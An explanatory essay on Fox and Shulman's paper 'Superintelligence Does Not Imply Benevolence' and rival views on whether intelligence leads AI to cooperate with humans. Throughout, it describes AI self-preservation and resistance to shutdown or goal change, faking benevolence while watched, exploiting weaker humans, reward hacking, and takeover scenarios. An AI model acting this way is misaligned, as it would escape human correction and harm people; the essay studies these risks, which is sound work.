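# Fox and Shulman's "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence"

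## What claim were Fox and Shulman answering?

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) is a six-page conference paper about how machines much more intelligent than people would treat them. Fox and Shulman conclude that greater intelligence and knowledge do not necessarily make an agent more benevolent. An AI could be extremely capable and still have goals that don't include human welfare, so its builders would have to design benevolence into it.

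The paper appeared in the proceedings of the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich in October 2010. Klaus Mainzer edited the proceedings for the Munich publisher Verlag Dr. Hut, and the paper is on pages 456 to 461, according to Fox's web page *AI Risk*. Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's publication list includes four other papers from the same conference, on topics such as the economics of software minds. Muehlhauser and Helm later cited Fox and Shulman among the writers who had warned that a powerful AI with goals unlike ours could be disastrous.

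Four terms recur in the argument. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Benevolence means acting for human welfare, whether as an end or as a means to something else. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal.

A plumber might do careful work because satisfied customers recommend her and she wants the income for her children. Her children's welfare is a final goal, and it gives her an instrumental reason to treat customers well. Her colleague might do equally careful work because he likes people to have warm, dry houses. By the definition above, both plumbers are benevolent, and most customers could not tell them apart. They would behave differently only on a job where nobody could discover shoddy work.

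### The convergence claim

Fox and Shulman were arguing against the convergence claim, the view that sufficiently intelligent agents will come to hold cooperative or moral values, whatever goals they started with. This view appeals to thoughtful people. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarised a lecture Fox gave on the same argument. Cannon accepted Fox's practical advice to engineer benevolence carefully and not wait for it to emerge. But he doubted that a superintelligence without benevolence could last, because he thought it would face the same evolutionary pressures that had made humans more benevolent.

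In its strongest form, the claim is that a highly intelligent agent cannot have terrible goals. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines two grounds for this. The first is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other, so no agent could have much of one and little of the other. The second combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises a moral fact has some motivation to act on it. If both views are true, a superintelligence, which would be very good at finding facts, would have some motivation to act on the moral facts it found.

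The claim also has an empirical version, which the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall stated most fully in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall pointed out that human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet in that time people have gone from small tribes in almost constant war to societies that live more or less at peace across whole continents. He argued that people became better mostly because they became smarter, and added that criminality falls as IQ rises.

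This is weak evidence about machines, because people of differing intelligence share the same inherited sympathies and live under the same police and courts. A correlation among them cannot show what intelligence would do in a mind without those sympathies or constraints. Hall had also described the history differently a few years earlier, calling the twentieth century the "Genocide Century" in the 2000 essay *Ethics for Machines* and writing that ethics had seemed to stand still while science raced ahead.

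### Hall's evolutionary invariants

Hall had a better argument. He expected that special rules protecting humans would not constrain a machine smarter than its makers, because it would find a loophole, reinterpret the rules or reprogram itself. So he thought the machine would need an ethics that was as valuable to it as to people.

In a 2006 lecture also called *Ethics for Machines*, Hall used a simple model to show why this is difficult. An AI has a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action, and a utility function, which scores those results. The AI takes the action with the highest score. It can correct its world model by comparing predictions with what happens, but it has no similar way to correct its utility function, because that function is its only standard of good and bad. Yet Hall also expected the machine's understanding to grow until its original concepts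 of good and bad no longer fitted the world it knew, much as a child outgrows "mine, mine, mine".

His solution was to look for invariants. In mathematics an invariant is a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes: a triangle keeps its angles however far one turns it. Hall wanted traits that would survive both competition between AIs and an AI's redesign of itself. The argument has five steps:

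1. Many self-improving AIs exist at once, with different goals, and they compete.
2. Traits that put an AI at a disadvantage disappear, because AIs with those traits lose out or edit them away.
3. Traits that help an AI whatever it wants will persist. These are the evolutionary invariants.
4. Some of the invariants also give an AI reasons to behave morally.
5. Engineers who start with good versions of those traits can therefore expect later generations to keep them, even after the AIs' other motives have changed beyond recognition.

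Hall named five such traits and said there could be more.

- **Knowledge.** Better predictions serve any goal, so no AI gains by giving up its interest in learning.
- **Self-interest.** At present engineers decide which designs to copy. Once AIs take part in design, Hall argued, an AI that promotes its own ideas will leave more of itself in the next generation than one that does not.
- **A long planning horizon.** Early chess programs would take a pawn with the queen because they had not looked one move further and seen the queen's capture. Hall thought that foresight would also favour honesty: the more intelligent minds there are nearby, the more likely they are to discover a cheat and retaliate.
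- **An understanding of evolutionary ethics.** By this Hall meant knowing how cooperation can spread through a population of selfish agents.
- **Guaranteed honesty.** An AI could publish the source code of its utility function, so that others could check what it wanted. AIs able to do this could set up joint projects quickly and without the mistrust that slows humans down.

Hall argued that self-interest belongs among the traits that are supposed to make machines moral, even though it looks out of place there. He said that an agent with no interest in its own future is hard to punish and may behave randomly or destructively. If an agent cares what happens to it, the community around it can influence it with both punishment and reward.

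The evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate came from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. When the more successful programs had more copies in the next generation, cooperative programs came to dominate. Hall saw in this a "moral ladder", in which the strategy that did best was often slightly nicer than the average of those around it. The nicest strategies "get eaten alive" when they are placed in the brutal populations of the early rounds.

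How far ahead a player plans matters a great deal here. Suppose that in each round two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5 and the victim nothing. Suppose also that the other player cooperates until the first betrayal and never afterwards. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to each round relative to the one before. Cooperating for ever is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *w* is one half or more. A short-sighted player with *w* = 0.2 gets 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from cheating, while a patient one with *w* = 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from cheating.

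Hall expected AIs to be very patient because they need not die, and he remarked that for ever is a long time to hide a misdeed. But the calculation also assumes that the injured player can withdraw cooperation and that the cheat will be worse off without it. That would not hold under a power asymmetry, a gap so large that the weaker party cannot reward or punish the stronger enough to affect its choices.

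Hall saw part of this problem himself. He wrote that differences in ability among AIs could be much greater than among humans, and that this could cancel the evolutionary pressure towards returning favours. He called an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath" and thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. He was hopeful because he expected progress to be gradual. He thought that hardware was scarce, software would be full of bugs at first, and new minds would need years to mature, so he expected about a decade between the first general AIs and AIs much more capable than people. During that decade, a community of rough equals would be able to discipline its members. If one AI pulled far ahead of the rest, the first step of the argument would fail.

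So Hall's view was weaker than the strongest form of the convergence claim. He thought AIs had "a very good chance" of becoming morally better than people if their makers gave them the right traits at the start. Fox and Shulman could deny that intelligence implies benevolence without denying this. They disagree with Hall about how much competition and foresight would do to make AIs moral after their makers had finished their work.

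### Waser, Kornai and the appeal to reason

Mark Waser put more weight on intelligence itself. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he proposed a foundation for ethics that would be an "attractor" in the space of intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. In the online post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he expected an intelligent agent to reason that a rational community will punish anyone who behaves unethically, if only by withholding help. The agent would therefore decide to be ethical in order to get assistance, prevent interference and achieve its own goals.

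In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) group Waser with Hall for this reason. They also describe Waser's principle of rational universal benevolence, under which an AI may form its own goals as long as it cooperates and leaves others free to pursue theirs. Like Hall, Waser was not complacent. He thought intelligent machines threatened human freedom and existence unless people took precautions, and that people would have to teach machines both how to be nice and why they should be.

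In Waser's reasoning, as in most of Hall's, the agent behaves well because it benefits from doing so, and its final goals need not change. A critic can accept this reasoning and still ask what the agent would do once it no longer needed anyone's help.

András Kornai, a Hungarian mathematician and linguist, tried to avoid that question by making morality a matter of logic. Fox and Shulman cannot have been answering him, because his paper, *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), came out four years after the Munich conference. But he used an older argument, which the American philosopher Alan Gewirth had set out in 1978. It starts from an agent's own point of view. Anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as worth pursuing. Nobody can pursue purposes without some freedom and well-being, so the agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary. It must therefore hold that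 others ought not to take them away, which amounts to claiming a right to them. But its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself. Gewirth concluded that every agent must act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own, and he called this the principle of generic consistency.

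Such a conclusion attracted Kornai because it would hold whatever the AI's goals were. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or utility function, because doing so is provably impossible. Kornai hoped to bind AIs to Gewirth's principle in the same way. He considered superintelligent machines an existential threat, and estimated that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about twelve digits, so he concluded that no physical lock could be reliable enough and that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough.

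Kornai's conclusion depends on a formal proof that Gewirth's argument works, and the weak point is the move from needing something to having a right to it. A machine might reason, "I need my freedom and will defend it," without thinking that anyone owes it that freedom. Kornai himself raised further difficulties. An AI might not recognise humans as agents of the relevant kind, or it might tolerate the contradiction, as people do all the time. It might even decide, on moral grounds, to remove all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again. Kornai was still applying Gewirth's principle to AIs in his April 2025 slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*.

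These arguments lead to benevolence in different ways, and someone who refutes one of them has not refuted the others. Fox and Shulman accordingly take the possible routes from intelligence to benevolence one at a time. An AI-generated abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives three:

- **Direct instrumental motives:** the AI treats people well because it gains something by doing so.
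- **Lasting benevolent dispositions:** the AI has a settled tendency to treat people well, which continues even when it gains nothing.
- **Valuing human welfare for its own sake:** the welfare of humans is one of the AI's final goals.

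## Would a far more powerful AI have reason to cooperate with humans?

Selfish agents often treat others well because they benefit from it, and Fox and Shulman had to explain why this direct instrumental motive would not apply to a superintelligence.

Fox listed four ways an agent can benefit from cooperating in *Benevolence*, a wiki entry last updated in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. For example, a baker who cares only about money gives customers bread because they give her cash. She gives strangers the full weight because they may talk about her shop. She runs after a man who has forgotten his change so that people will think she is honest by nature and trust her where they can't check. She keeps the kitchen clean because an inspector could close it.

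All four reasons depend on what other people can do. In the lecture that Cannon reported, Fox said that this kind of benevolence comes from others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that people might be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. An AI has little reason to cooperate in exchange for things it can make itself. It needs a good reputation among humans only if it will need them later. If it understands people much better than they understand it, it can fake a good character. The courts won't deter it if the police can't catch it.

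Fox concluded that benevolence is instrumentally valuable to an AI only when humans are "at roughly equal power to it". This condition seems too strong, because the weaker party only needs to be able to change what the stronger one gets. A shopper is far weaker than a supermarket chain, but the chain serves her properly because it wants her money and a court would hear her complaint.

### A repeated game between unequal players

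The following prisoner's dilemma, which is not in Fox and Shulman's paper, can illustrate how much the weaker party must be able to do before the stronger party has a reason to cooperate.

Let *R* be what an AI earns in each round while it and the humans cooperate. Let *T* be what it earns in a round when it exploits them. After that the humans punish it for ever as best they can, and it earns *P* per round. If *w* again stands for the weight the AI gives to the next round, cooperating for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *w*), and exploiting the humans is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation therefore pays when *R* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wP*, which rearranges to

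*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The earlier figures, *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, again give a threshold of one half. If the humans grow weaker, their punishment hurts the AI less and *P* rises.

| AI's earnings per round under punishment (*P*) | Lowest weight at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | no weight below 1 is enough |

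When *P* reaches 3, the AI does as well without human cooperation as with it, so it gains two extra points from the betrayal and loses nothing in later rounds. Hall expected AIs to be patient, but patience gives the AI no reason to cooperate in this case.

Poor monitoring has a similar effect. Suppose the humans could still reduce *P* to 1, but they notice each betrayal only with probability *q*, and the AI keeps cheating until they notice. The lowest sufficient weight is then 1/(1 + *q*). If they catch one betrayal in ten, this weight is 0.91, and if they catch one in a hundred, it is 0.99.

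Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy from Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A selfish player could use a variant that plays tit-for-tat with anyone who can retaliate and exploits anyone who can't. Against a partner who must keep cooperating, the variant earns 5 points a round, while ordinary tit-for-tat earns 3. The two strategies behave identically among equals. So if an AI had treated people well while they could still punish it, people could not tell from its record which strategy it was following.

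### Trade, and what happened to the horses

Economists have a reason to doubt that *P* would ever get that high. Trade can be worthwhile even with someone who is worse than you at everything, because it depends on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than the other party would.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in fees, so she does better to pay $300 to Betty, an accountant who takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might give people a vaccine formula in exchange for looking after its servers, because it could not use the same computing time for both repairs and finding primes. Greater intelligence does not end this kind of trade, because the more an AI can achieve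 with an hour of computing, the more it gives up by doing chores.

Salib and Goldstein say the AI would have reason to cooperate only if something scarce limits what it can do and human workers use little of it. If the AI is short of chips, it can employ people without using up many, because people can live without chips. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive means fewer primes, and it would do better to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

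Comparative advantage shows that trading with Betty is better for Alice than ignoring her, but not that it is better than robbing her. Alice would save another $290 if she could take over Betty's office and install a machine that did tax returns for $10, but the law stops her. A sufficiently powerful AI would have the option of taking what humans have. Its choice would depend on whether the land, energy and materials that support a human could produce more in some other use.

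A paper discussed at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, uses the collapse of Britain's working horse population to argue that neither trade nor competition between superintelligences is likely to save humans. The economic historian Gregory Clark put that population at its peak of 3.25 million in 1901, when horses ploughed fields, pulled wagons and carried soldiers. By 1924 the internal combustion engine had replaced so many that fewer than two million were left. Horses were no worse at pulling than before, and no doubt they could still have done some jobs at a low enough price, but an owner has no reason to keep a horse whose work doesn't pay for its feed.

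Humans do have options that horses lacked, such as withholding work on purpose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) builds on this, assuming a superintelligence that is stronger than humans, greedy, and indifferent to them. If people can move between rival superintelligences, one that takes everything they have drives them away and loses the future income from them. Even if people can't leave, the superintelligence takes only part of what they make, and they can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to survive.

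A powerful AI could have a selfish reason to limit how much it takes from people. Suppose people would produce 100 units if the AI took nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point of their output that it takes. If it took everything, they would produce nothing. The AI gets the most by taking half. People then produce 50 units, of which the AI gets 25 and they keep 25. But if the AI could get 30 units by using the same land and energy itself, it would gain by removing the people.

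### Contracts with AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, to make trade more attractive than conflict. AIs are currently property, and an owner has strong reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the owner's. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and humans have reason to strike first.

In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if they leave each other alone, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma played once, so both attack. A peace treaty would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000,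 so trading earns more than attacking.

That sum gives later trades the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but at many discount rates no number of trades would be enough. If each trade counts *w* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which reaches 5,000 only when *w* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. How much patience 0.9994 requires depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it means valuing next year about 80 per cent as much as this year. With one a month, it means more than 99 per cent. In the model, peace is therefore the better choice when trade is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

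Even then, war remains possible. If one side expects the other to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too, but nothing if it is caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would also help here, by showing them that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade keeps the peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides could do each other serious harm and shared human sympathies, so neither case tests what happens when one side could destroy the other without loss to itself.

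Another of their examples can be adapted to show how a wider gap in power affects bargaining. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AI would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent. The AI can then expect about 98 per cent from fighting, so both sides could still gain from a peaceful split, but humans could keep no more than about 2 per cent.

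Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain almost nothing from trade. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib said the same about AIs with nothing to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein therefore agree with Fox and Shulman about this limiting case. How far off it is remains an open question, but Salib and Goldstein think it is very far off, because the AI would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted and worked too fast for the losers to destroy what they had.

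Fox and Shulman also recognize that contracts could eventually help an AI become too strong to need its trading partners, because an AI that can own property can buy computing power. They propose forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, with penalties severe enough to deter them. This works only while humans can still enforce the penalties.

### Law among the AIs

Perhaps humans don't need to punish a powerful AI if other AIs will do it. Hanson (2009) suggested something close to this in *Prefer law to values*. As long as robots are not much more capable than people, he wrote, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, as they would want immigrants to be. Later, when humans have few skills to sell, they will be like retirees choosing a country. A retiree cares more about low prices and protection from theft than about whether the locals need her skills. If robots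 settle their own disputes by the same law that protects human property, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an online essay that develops Hanson's idea, explains why AIs with no sympathy for humans might still uphold such a law. In a large group, law works because those who hold most of the power are ready to crush anyone who preys on the weak. To rob a minority safely, an agent must first win over a majority, and anyone it approaches may report it. Agents also have a reason not to join, because a majority that has robbed one group may later rob another that includes some of the original robbers. Neither deterrent depends on the victims' strength, so humans could be safe even if they were weak.

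The essay gives two conditions for powerful AIs to have reason to cooperate with humans. No AI can be stronger than all the others combined, and there must be no obvious line at which the law could stop applying. A clear line would let each AI expect the others to take the same side, and would make it easier to believe that robbing humans would not lead to more robberies. The essay therefore recommends a single body of law for everyone, and a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures to blur the line between humans and machines.

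The second condition looks hard to meet, since the difference between humans and AIs is such an obvious dividing line. AIs might also find it easier than people to conspire. If they published the source code of their goals, as Hall wanted, an AI planning to dispossess humans could use it to find out which other AIs it could safely ask to join.

Hall's community of AIs might discipline its members and still do little for humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his argument that an AI would gain more by specialising and trading than by improving itself alone, which counts against one AI racing ahead of the others. But they add that a community of AIs that traded with one another could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

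Shulman had discussed a related possibility at Oxford in January 2010, nine months before the Munich conference. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) considered programs that can do almost any human job and that their owners can copy cheaply. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "software superorganisms", groups of related programs whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as ants do for their colony. Deleting a program does little to set back its aims if a thousand copies go on pursuing them.

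So selection could produce a great deal of cooperation, as Hall hoped, without extending it to humans. Ants in the same colony cooperate closely with each other but still eat beetles. Shulman thought superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems, but that their capacities and internal coordination could also increase the risk of their overriding human values. Superorganisms would also weaken the deterrent against conspiracy, because a program can recruit copies that already share its aims without risking exposure.

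A reader raised a simpler problem in a comment under Hanson's post, asking why engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law wouldn't give them other values as well. Hanson's retirees are safest if the robots respect the law even when they could get away with breaking it. An engineer who can ensure that has already done much of the work that Fox and Shulman said was necessary.

### Concern for animals

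In his lecture, Fox cited how people treat animals, particularly horses, to show how little the weak can expect from the self-interest of the strong. Cannon replied that Fox's view was too narrow, because the animal rights movement is gaining influence. Some people have taken the side of animals even though animals cannot vote, strike or go to court.

The example is poor evidence for instrumental benevolence, though it does show that power is not the only thing that matters. Farm animals are among the most useful animals to people, and Salib and Goldstein cite work on how badly factory farms treat them and how hard it is to prevent this by law. Hens' usefulness has kept them in existence but has not led people to treat them well. Most people who campaign for hens have nothing to gain from them and care about the hens themselves. An AI that cared about humans in that way would not need an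 instrumental reason to treat them well.

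## Would reflection lead an AI to care about people?

An AI with nothing to gain from treating people well might still do so, either from a settled disposition or because it cared about them. For example, a waiter who is polite out of habit will be polite to a customer he'll never see again, even if he doesn't care about him, but a waiter who does care will also warn the customer if the fish is bad. Fox and Shulman doubted that a very intelligent AI would become benevolent in either way unless its makers planned for it.

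### Habits formed while weak

An AI might depend on people and cooperate with them for years before it became powerful. Humans who live this way often find it hard to stop cooperating, because working out whether each lie would benefit them takes effort, their faces can give them away when they lie, and hardly anyone can drop a scruple at will.

An AI that could rewrite its own software would have a reason to delete a habit of deferring to people if the habit no longer served its goals. It might do so easily, and its makers might not be able to prevent it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), imagined an AI whose makers had given it a revulsion to changing its own code. He expected the AI to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it could not. An AI with a habit of not hurting people could get around the habit in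 the same way, by building a machine that lacked it.

An AI would have no reason to do this if it wanted people to be safe from other machines as well as from itself. So a habit of kindness is much more secure in an AI that also values people's safety.

### Goal preservation

People who start out with selfish motives sometimes come to value others' welfare. In the LessWrong entry, Fox described a moral shift, which he attributed to Immanuel Kant: people who were kind for their own advantage learn to value kindness for its own sake. A baker might give customers full weight for twenty years because it is good for business, then find on the day she sells the shop that she would be ashamed to cheat her last customer.

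Fox thought a sufficiently powerful AI was unlikely to change in this way, because changing your goals generally makes you less likely to achieve the ones you have. He cited Omohundro, whose argument runs as follows:

1. As in Hall's model, an agent judges the predicted results of each action by its present goals.
2. If it can modify itself, one possible action is to change its goals.
3. It predicts that after the change it would pursue the new goals and neglect the old ones.
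4. By its present goals, that future is usually worse than one in which it goes on pursuing them.
5. So it usually rejects the change, and tries to stop anyone else from making it.

In Omohundro's example, a malicious arsonist tries to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. But the argument applies to attractive changes too. Suppose an AI runs a city archive and wants only to save as many old books as it can. It has enough money to save 1,000 a year. Someone suggests that it should also care about the comfort of the readers, which would lead it to spend half the money on heating and chairs and save only 500 books a year. The AI refuses, even if it correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, because it currently cares only about saving books.

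If someone had offered the baker a pill at the start of her career that would make her value honesty more than profit, she too might have refused it for selfish reasons. She changed because nobody asked her and the change was too gradual for her to notice. Fox and Shulman's argument therefore depends on a powerful AI noticing such changes and being able to prevent them.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, describes drives like goal preservation as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the lecture he allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's goals are stored physically, so they take up space and others may be able to inspect them. He thought two of the exceptions unlikely in practice. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting the goal in its memory to have a particular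 value, or it might delete parts of a very large set of goals to save storage if it expected never to use them.

"Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" relies on Steve Omohundro's principle that an AI will usually try to keep its goals from changing. Omohundro noted exceptions, and he credited the third to Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would badly harm the agent itself, and then show its new goals to its opponents. They would have reason to leave it alone because they could see that its threat was sincere.

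The same reasoning can lead an AI to become kind. Suppose the city can read the archive AI's goals and will cut its budget to enough for 300 books a year unless it really cares about readers. The AI would save 300 books a year by keeping its current goals and 500 by changing them, so it changes them. It will then preserve its new goals even if it later becomes too powerful to need the city's money, because it will judge any proposal to stop caring about readers by goals that include caring about them.

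*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes this idea further and suggests that many kinds of AI might come to have similar components in their goals because they all need to deal with other agents. But the archive AI would prefer to pretend to care about readers. If it spent half its money on them without caring about them, it would save 500 books a year for now and 1,000 once it no longer needed the city. It would do equally well with a sincere concern for readers that it had arranged to expire then. So while people still had some power over an AI, they would have to be able to read its goals and check that those goals would last. The commitments an agent finds useful also need not be kind ones. Shulman's own example was a desire for revenge.

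### Simple and complex goals

An AI that preserves its goals would keep bad ones as well as good ones, so its initial goals matter a great deal. According to Cannon, Fox argued in the lecture that neither simple nor complex goals would necessarily be safe.

An AI with a simple goal might use up things that people value. Omohundro thought that even a chess-playing robot could become dangerous if it were powerful enough. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't win games while it was off, and it would try to take over other machines, because more computing power would help it win.

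Cannon asked whether an AI could succeed at winning chess games, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the conditions those activities depend on. Such an AI would defeat itself, and he doubted that it would count as superintelligent. This is a good reason to expect a clever AI to protect whatever its goal requires, but the goal may not require much. A chess robot needs an opponent, but a weak chess program would be enough. An AI that aims to minimize cancer doesn't need patients to exist at all.

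Fox argued that the atoms of the universe could be arranged in a huge number of ways, and that people could survive in only a very narrow range of them. An AI with an arbitrary complex goal would therefore probably aim at an arrangement outside that range.

That argument is persuasive about goals picked at random, but engineers don't pick goals at random. Most long strings of letters are not English sentences, yet people write English sentences all the time. The comparison supports Fox's practical conclusion, since picking letters at random won't produce a readable page, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build an AI that cares about people if someone were trying to.

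### Competing goals

Cannon also objected to Fox's reason for thinking that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goals towards benevolence. As Cannon reported it, Fox argued that a superintelligence would lack the contradictory goals that cause many people to change over time. Cannon called this weak because natural intelligence has competing goals, and so do existing computer programs, which change their behaviour to suit the context. He questioned whether an inflexible mind could be superintelligent at all.

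But flexible behaviour doesn't require flexible goals. A route planner that balances time against tolls can choose the motorway one day and the back roads the next because the traffic has changed, even though its goals haven't. Omohundro gives a reason in his lecture for an AI to settle conflicts between its goals with a fixed trade-off like this one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up better off. Other agents can also exploit such a person. An AI that could inspect itself would have reason to replace such preferences with a consistent ranking, and then to preserve it.

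Cannon's objection is stronger before the AI has settled how to rank its goals. Omohundro accepted that the first advanced AIs might have goals buried in complicated code and would need to clarify those goals. If the goals conflict, something other than the goals must decide which prevails. But a soldier who feels both loyalty and pity may become more merciful during a war, or less. So conflict between goals makes change possible, but it doesn't make the change likely to favour people, especially if none of the goals concerns them.

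### Petersen's argument from coherence

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that working out an unclear goal tends to lead towards ethics. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) begins by showing how vague even a silly goal is. Suppose a company builds an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Do staples count? Does a clip count if it is too flimsy to hold paper, or if there is nobody left to use it? Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the rest of its goal.

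Learning a final goal seems impossible because of a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an AI revises its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason must already have been its real goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Yet people often seem to learn new final goals. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed and improved.

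Petersen answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence, which means making its beliefs, plans and the possible versions of its goal fit together. Coherence can rule out some versions without itself being a goal. For instance, an AI can't consistently want both to make tiny paperclips and to avoid making them.

He then argues that coherence would lead the AI to take account of other agents. An agent's plans have to fit with what it will want later. He borrows the case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To go through with it, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, so she seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

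Software can be copied and divided, so an AI would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen thinks the AI is also connected to its designers, because it is continuing a project they began. Finding out what they wanted, presumably paperclips that people could use, therefore helps it find out what it wants. The designers' goals are entangled with other people's, so the AI ends up looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everyone's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

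It is doubtful that an AI would adopt its designers' goals just because it understood them. A woman raised to run her family's hotel may understand perfectly what her parents wanted and still become a dentist. The lack of a sharp line between agents also gives Petersen less support than he needs, because an AI could coherently give great weight to its exact copies, a little to its designers and almost none to strangers.

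The argument works better for an AI built to treat its makers' intentions as evidence about its goal. Such an AI would have a reason to find out what people wanted when its instructions were unclear. But much of its benevolence would then come from how its makers designed it.

Petersen accepts that his argument would not cover an AI with a goal so simple that it had nothing to learn, such as making clips of one exact size from one exact alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and notes that several plausible claims are much less likely to be true together than separately. His summary relies on six claims, five that he thinks Bostrom accepts and one of his own. If they were independent, each would need to be about 82 per cent likely for the six to have a 30 per cent chance of all being true.

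### Goals that training is still shaping

Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that has goals, can predict how a change would affect them, and can refuse the change. An AI early in training may meet none of these conditions. After it attempts a task, a training algorithm adjusts its internal connections to make rewarded behavior more likely, and the AI does not choose the adjustments. At this stage, goal preservation cannot stop an AI from either gaining or losing concern for people.

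Training might tend to produce concern for people if intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, as the philosopher Peter Railton has suggested. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI could be excellent at writing ethics papers and at working out what it ought to do without wanting to do it.

Dung also points out that developers can train a system to be very good at earning more or less any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because they could score points that way without playing the game properly. Their goal came from the reward rather than from their skill. Dung leaves open whether this would still hold for a superintelligence. Perhaps only some kinds of reward can produce an ability to solve many different real problems, which would limit the goals such an AI could have.

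Even a well-chosen reward can teach an AI different things. An AI rewarded for treating people well may learn to care about people, to want approval, or to behave well only when it thinks trainers are watching. All three would look the same during training. If the AI came to understand the training process, it would also have a reason to behave as the trainers wished, to keep them from changing its goals.

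### Moral knowledge and conduct in current AIs

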